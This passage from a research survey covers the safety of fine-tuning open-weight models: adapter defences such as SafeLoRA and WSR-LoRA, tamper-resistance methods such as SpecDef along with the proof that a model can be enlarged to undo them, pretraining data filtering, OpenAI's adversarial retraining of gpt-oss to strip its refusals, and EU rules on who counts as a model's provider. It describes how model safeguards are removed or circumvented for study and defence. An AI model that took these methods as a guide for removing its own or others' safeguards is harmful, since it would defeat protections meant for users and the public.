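where $\lVert V\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. Multiplying by $C$ keeps mainly the parts of the change that run along directions in which post-training had moved the weights a lot. If $\Delta W$ and $C\,\Delta W$ point in similar directions, the adapter stays as it is. If their similarity falls below a threshold, $C\,\Delta W$ replaces the original change in that layer. Hsu and colleagues had to do this in about 11 percent of the layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35 percent in Llama-3-8B.

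Computing $C$ takes under a hundredth of a second on an H100, and the user only needs disk space for the second model. But $V$ also contains everything else the model learned in post-training, so the method protects safety only indirectly.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested it on their own adapters. Here are the most accurate versions for the two 8B models, with accuracy and harmful answers in percent:

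| Model and task | LoRA accuracy | LoRA harmful | SafeLoRA accuracy | SafeLoRA harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 68.5 | 6.9 | 67.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama 8B, Science10k | 74.1 | 3.6 | 69.9 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 8B, GSM8K | 76.8 | 7.0 | 81.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 8B, Science10k | 77.7 | 5.7 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

SafeLoRA helped on maths and did harm on science, where both accuracy and safety got worse. Nobody should apply it without testing the result.

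*Weight-space reparameterization*, which Kim and colleagues published in October 2026, protects safety during training instead of afterwards. Refusals depend on combinations of weights, so freezing the individual weights that matter most for them works poorly. Suppose a row of a matrix holds the weights 3 and 1, and harmful requests always activate both of its inputs with a strength of 1, so the output is 4. If the program freezes the 3 and training moves the 1 to 2, the output becomes 5 and the refusal may fail. If the program instead freezes the sum of the two weights and lets only their difference change, training can move them to 3.5 and 0.5, and the output for harmful requests stays at 4.

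To find such combinations, the method runs harmful requests paired with refusals through the model and records the inputs to each layer. Singular value decomposition of these inputs gives a matrix $U$ of their main directions, and $\widetilde{W} = WU$ expresses the weights in the new coordinates. The method then measures how strongly the loss on the refusals depends on each entry of $\widetilde{W}$, freezes the 10 percent of entries with the strongest effect and trains the rest.

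In a preliminary test on Llama-2-7B, 53.8 percent of answers were harmful after ordinary full-parameter training. Freezing half of the original weights reduced this to 18.4 percent, while freezing a tenth of the new coordinates reduced it to 14.7 percent. A later comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat shows a smaller benefit from changing coordinates. When the program used the same importance measure to choose which weights to freeze in both cases, 9.2 percent of answers were harmful in the original coordinates and 6.9 percent in the new ones, but maths accuracy was 1.4 points lower in the new ones.

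There is also a version for adapters, WSR-LoRA, which Kim and colleagues compared with SafeLoRA. Their harmful-answer rate averages one set of plain requests and three sets of disguised ones, and counts any answer that does not open with a refusal:

| Model and task | LoRA accuracy | LoRA harmful | SafeLoRA accuracy | SafeLoRA harmful | WSR-LoRA accuracy | WSR-LoRA harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
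| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 36.2 | 25.9 | 31.1 | 8.3 | 33.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 24.8 | 8.2 | 23.0 | 6.3 | 25.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 25.3 | 5.8 | 22.0 | 3.9 | 24.0 | 4.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, news topics | 92.8 | 7.5 | 83.2 | 5.7 | 93.3 | 8.0 |

WSR-LoRA usually lost less accuracy than SafeLoRA for a similar gain in safety, but on sorting news stories by topic it gave no safety gain. Of the four cases in the table, only Llama 2 trained on maths benefited much. The benefit was larger still when Kim and colleagues safety-trained the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B themselves and then trained it on GSM8K. There, 47.5 percent of answers were harmful with an ordinary adapter, 10.4 percent with WSR-LoRA and 10.3 percent with SafeLoRA, but SafeLoRA lost about nine points of accuracy and WSR-LoRA lost none. Each result comes from one seed. After ordinary adapter training on GSM8K, Llama-2-7B-Chat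 still refused every plainly worded harmful request in this test, and its safety declined only on disguised ones.

The method also needs more memory than many single-GPU users have. The full-parameter version used 96 GB on an Nvidia B200 and took about ten minutes to find the directions and 39 minutes to train. The adapter version took roughly 16 minutes in total and used 53 GB. That is more memory than any home card has, though shorter texts and smaller batches would presumably reduce it. WSR-LoRA starts its adapter in the same way as PiSSA, the variant that collapsed in reinforcement learning, and Kim and colleagues tested only supervised training, so it may not work with GRPO.

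### What the tools do by default

In 2023 Qi and colleagues suggested that open-source training tools could mix in safety examples by default. The usual tools seem to leave this to the user. The TRL run described earlier loads a model, trains an adapter and saves it without testing whether the model still refuses anything. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained with TRL but had to adapt SafeLoRA from IBM's separate code, and Kim and colleagues publish their method in their own repository.

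A basic safety check takes little compute. Generating 200-token answers to 1,840 harmful requests takes about 20 minutes at the 300 tokens per second that Unsloth reports for a free T4. Llama Guard 3, which can judge the answers, has 8 billion parameters and fits on the same card in 4-bit form. The user should run the check before and after fine-tuning and read some of the flagged answers, since the judge may flag an answer because of a single letter.

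## Attempts to limit what retuning an open model can do

Refusal examples, SafeLoRA and a safety check after training all depend on the user wanting the model to stay safe. The developer of an open-weight model can't count on that. Deliberately removing safety behaviour is cheap, and once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall or correct their copies. Some researchers have therefore tried to build models that resist harmful retraining or never learn dangerous facts. Developers can also test before release how dangerous a modified version could become, and the European Union has rules on who is responsible for a modified model.

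### Weights that resist retraining

In 2023 Henderson and colleagues proposed self-destructing models, which would be hard to adapt to harmful uses. Several methods followed, including TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues, which trains a model against simulated tampering before release. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred further training steps, and often fewer, consistently undid the existing defences. The paper's experiments did not include TAR because it took a lot of compute to run and earlier tests had found that it damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

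Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, compared ten earlier defences by counting the training steps a protected model needed to score 60 percent on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons. In the harshest condition, models protected by nine of the ten defences reached that score in fewer than 70 steps.

They then built their own defence, SpecDef, which relies on a limit on the learning rate. Suppose the error along one direction of the weights is $E = \frac{c}{2}\theta^2$, where $c$ is the *curvature*, or how sharply the error rises. One step at learning rate $\eta$ changes $\theta$ to $(1 - \eta c)\,\theta$, which is closer to zero only if $\eta$ is below $2/c$. At higher rates, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the error keeps growing. If the curvature is 10,000 times as high, the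 largest usable learning rate is 10,000 times lower, and corrections that small disappear when the computer rounds the weights.

SpecDef raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. It multiplies the strongest pieces of a few weight matrices by a large factor and inserts an extra layer after each one that divides by the same factor. Take a single weight that multiplies its input $x$ by 2. SpecDef might replace it with a weight $w$ of 20,000, followed by a weight of 0.0001, so the output is still $2x$. But if $g$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the output, one step on the second weight now changes the output by

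$$-\eta\, g\, w^2 x^2 = -\eta\, g\, x^2 \times 4\times10^{8},$$

while one step on the original weight would have changed it by $-\eta\, g\, x^2$. The same learning rate moves the output 400 million times as far. Adam, which rescales corrections to similar sizes, would still move it about 20,000 times as far.

Rosati and colleagues applied this to five layers of Llama 3.1 8B. With a large enough factor, the model collapsed at every learning rate they tried, before it could learn the hazardous biology or the harmful answers. They count a collapsed model as a successful defence. Adapter training on gpt-oss 20B failed in the same way. The protected model's scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by at most a point, and the procedure takes seconds.

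SpecDef has serious drawbacks for anyone with one GPU. It blocks harmless training as well as harmful training, so nobody could teach a protected model school maths or Turkish. It could prevent ordinary fine-tuning from accidentally removing refusals, but only because it blocks that fine-tuning altogether. Rounding the weights to fewer bits also ruins a protected model, which rules out the 4-bit versions that most home users need. When the factor was too small, some harmful training runs reached their target sooner than on the unprotected model.

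The paper's main result is a proof that such defences have a limit. Under standard assumptions, only changes to the weight matrices can raise the curvature without bound, so every defence that works by slowing training has to use them. Someone who knows about the defence can cancel those changes by making the model larger. The extra memory and computation grow in proportion to the added size, and a stronger defence increases them only slightly. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, undoing the strongest version of the defence required enlarging the model to about 5 billion parameters. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 GB, and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

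An 8B model enlarged by the same factor would have more than 200 GB of weights, which would stop a person with a gaming GPU but not a well-funded group. Rosati and colleagues accept this and recommend such methods against accidents and unskilled users, not determined ones. They think real security would need something else, such as special hardware or cryptography. Work on training-based defences has continued since, for example in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

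### Leaving the knowledge out

Post-training mostly hides what a model knows, so a little more training can bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, therefore removed dangerous material from the pretraining text so that the model would have nothing to recover. They chose biology that experts regard as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons.

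Their filter works in two stages, because reading every document closely would take too much computing. A program first searches for words on a blocklist and keeps the roughly 92 percent of documents that contain few or none of them. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then reads the rest and decides which are actually about the hazardous topics. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the language model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped everything the blocklist had flagged, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents.

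The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering the training data. On WMDP-Bio, a test with four options per question, always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. They therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it. Filtering made no clear difference on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

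The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much training on the missing material as the best post-training defences did. The researchers tested this in four runs, two with adapters and two with full-parameter training, each using up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Harmless training on Wikipedia text did not weaken the filtered models, but it quickly disabled *circuit breaking*, a post-training defence that uses adapters to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

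Rosati and colleagues got a less impressive result. In their harshest condition, a filtered model from the same project reached 60 percent on WMDP-Bio after about 126 steps. The other nine defences failed sooner, and in a milder condition the filtered model had not reached 60 percent after 510 steps. Part of the rise may be test-taking skill, since the longest answer is often the correct one. But O'Brien and colleagues used the same learning rate for all their runs, and, as with comparisons between adapters and full-parameter training, a result at one learning rate may not hold at another. They acknowledge that their tests show only the minimum an attacker could achieve.

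They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred can run more. They expect an attacker to find it harder to get the data. The texts and test questions they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and actually dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. It is unknown how much of it an attacker would need.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each with a paper's abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models answered them well. Adding circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defenses withstood both retraining and a supplied text. They point out that someone who can find such a text could also read it without a model.

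Filtering also seems to work only for facts. Two other groups removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data, and their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or eagerness to comply doesn't depend on particular documents. If so, filtering offers no protection against emergent misalignment or lost refusals, the two changes that cheap adapters have most often produced. Teaching the filtered models invented biology misinformation didn't help either, and often raised their scores on the biology tests.

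All of this evidence comes from models of one size, tested mainly with multiple-choice questions. The models had no chat training and are weaker than other open models of the same size. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a partial test on a much stronger model. OpenAI filtered its pretraining data for hazardous content and cut several biology datasets by about half. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut. Halving a dataset leaves most of its facts in, so this result is weak evidence against removing them altogether, but it shows that a light filter may have no measurable effect.

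### Testing the worst case before release

Developers of open models still usually report how often the released version refuses harmful requests. This measures little, because anyone can change that version. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for tampering, warns that results on the original model alone can make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how much harm a capable adversary could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with strong technical skills, good reinforcement learning software and at least a million dollars for GPU time. This adversary could not build a model like gpt-oss but could train it further. The researchers played this role, using OpenAI's best training methods on the larger version, gpt-oss-120b.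 They removed its refusals, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

The benchmark for danger was a level that OpenAI calls High. In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared their modified models with o3, an OpenAI model that had fallen below that level:

| Question | Biology | Cybersecurity |
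|---|---|---|
| Did the extra training help? | Yes, on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slightly, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the others; about equal on outside tests | Level or worse |
| Compared with other open models | Generally the best, by a small margin | Not tested |
| Where it fell short | Finding errors in laboratory procedures, where experts did better | Simulated networks, where no model succeeded without hints |

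In cybersecurity the original model had never refused, so removing refusals did not help. It failed mostly because it worked poorly as an agent, for example by mismanaging its time and abandoning good approaches too early. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

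The study is still the most direct attempt to measure what retraining could add to a strong open model, but "worst case" overstates it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were small, that their tools were simple, and that they did not restore the hazardous text OpenAI had filtered out. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because they judged the model too far from OpenAI's "High" threshold for it. The comparison with o3 was also slightly out of date. In July 2025 OpenAI had begun to treat a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so models near o3 were not far from that threshold. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision, although SecureBio, a non-profit group, worked with it on some of the biology tests.

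The test also happened only once, while the weights remain available indefinitely. A model that was hard to make dangerous in 2025 may become easier to make dangerous as training methods improve. A company can then withdraw or restrict a hosted model, but not copies that people have already downloaded.

### The argument over marginal risk

OpenAI's decision also relied on *marginal risk*, the harm that a release adds to what people can already do. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. Withholding gpt-oss would therefore have denied little to people with bad intentions, who could download DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 instead. It would also have deprived researchers of a model whose internals they could examine and retrain, which the research on emergent misalignment, on describing weight changes and on hidden traits required.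 O'Brien and colleagues, who worry about open models, also list transparency, research and less concentrated power among the benefits of such models.

However, small increases add up. If each new open model scored three points above the previous best on a test of dangerous knowledge, every release would pass as a minor change, but after ten releases the best score would be 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues give this warning themselves and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. They expect that even small open models may eventually reach High if progress continues.

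The comparison also depends on what other developers have done. After one careless release, others can release equally dangerous models without adding marginal risk. In OpenAI's study, the researchers retrained only their own model, gpt-oss, and left the rival open models as they were. The rivals were therefore more dangerous than their scores suggest, and the study probably exaggerates how much risk gpt-oss added, as the researchers point out.

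Marginal risk is a reasonable basis for one company's decision about one model, because it measures the risk that decision adds. It makes a poor standing rule, because a series of releases that each added little risk would never break it, however much they added in total. A limit on total capability, like the one OpenAI also applied, at least sets a point at which releases stop, but it binds only the developers who accept it.

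### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market. Providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the law presumes to be those trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, must also assess and reduce serious risks throughout the model's life. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model is in this top group.

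The Act doesn't say when someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or serious risks. The indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the modifier can't find or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for the top group and a third of $10^{23}$ for other models. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, such as the data used for it, unless the original belongs to the top group.

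Nobody with one graphics card will get near this. A fast consumer card performs at most about $10^{14}$ operations a second, so in twelve hours it performs at most

$$10^{14} \times 43{,}200 \approx 4\times10^{18}.$$

A third of $10^{23}$ is $3.3\times10^{22}$, roughly 8,000 times as many. The card would have to run continuously for more than ten years to reach that threshold, or about a thousand years for a model in the top group. Even large laboratories would rarely exceed the threshold by reinforcement learning alone. Another company repeating the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 would have used about 5 percent as much GPU time as pretraining took, well below a third.

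Computing is also a weak guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the models in *Deep Ignorance* took

$$6 \times 6.9\times10^{9} \times 550\times10^{9} \approx 2.3\times10^{22}$$

operations. The longest attempts to teach them the missing biology used 305 million tokens, or about $1.3\times10^{19}$ operations. That is 0.06 percent of the original figure, some 600 times below the threshold, in what the researchers believe was the heaviest test of its kind. Lost refusals take far less, since Guo and colleagues saw them after training on 100 harmless examples.

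The Commission admits that few modifications may meet its criterion now and describes it as a rule for the future. It also calls the one-third figure indicative, so one could argue that a small run counts if it makes a powerful model much more dangerous. In the guidelines, the Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications. By implication, developers of the most capable open models should foresee the effects of smaller ones and include them in their own risk assessments, much as OpenAI did voluntarily.

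The rule on modifiers seems not to have changed in 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) does not list the rule among its changes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still says that not every modification creates a new model. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a separate set of answers from the Commission's AI Office adds that duties may depend on how far someone has changed the model and how much operational control they have over the result. The computing thresholds could still change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that the Commission planned to review them that year.

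Enforcement has changed more than the rule. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to examine models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These powers apply to providers, so they cover the company that released the model but not the person who retrained it at home.

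The EU's Omnibus bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, regardless of how much computing went into the model. The ban covers both those who supply such systems and those who deploy them for that purpose. Because it covers use, it can apply to a model that someone retrained overnight, although enforcing it still requires finding the person.

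### Hosted training and training at home

A company that trains models for customers on its own machines can read the training data and refuse the job, test the finished model before anyone uses it, and close the customer's account if the model turns out to be harmful. The Commission's guidelines recognize this difference, suggesting that control over the weights may help decide who has modified a model and giving fine-tuning through a hosted service as an example.

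Screening training data catches only the obvious cases. *TamperBench* notes that people have written data that produces harmful behaviour without triggering a provider's checks. Harmless-looking data can also pass and do damage, as happened with the ordinary instructions that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals and the number lists in subliminal learning. Testing the trained model is a better check, and a hosted service can do it cheaply for every job.

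None of this happens at home unless the user wants it. TRL and Unsloth run on the user's own machine, where no company sees the data, the training or the result. The tools' developers could add a default safety test to help people who remove a model's refusals by accident, but anyone else could delete it because the code is open.

Hosts also have less control over open-weight models than over closed ones. If Tinker refused a job on Qwen3-8B, the customer could download the same weights and train them on a gaming card. Training a model as large as Kimi K2 would take a rack of data-center GPUs, so screening by hosts matters most for the largest open models. But people can still train those on GPUs rented by the hour, using their own software, and a company that rents out only the machines has no routine reason to look at the training data.
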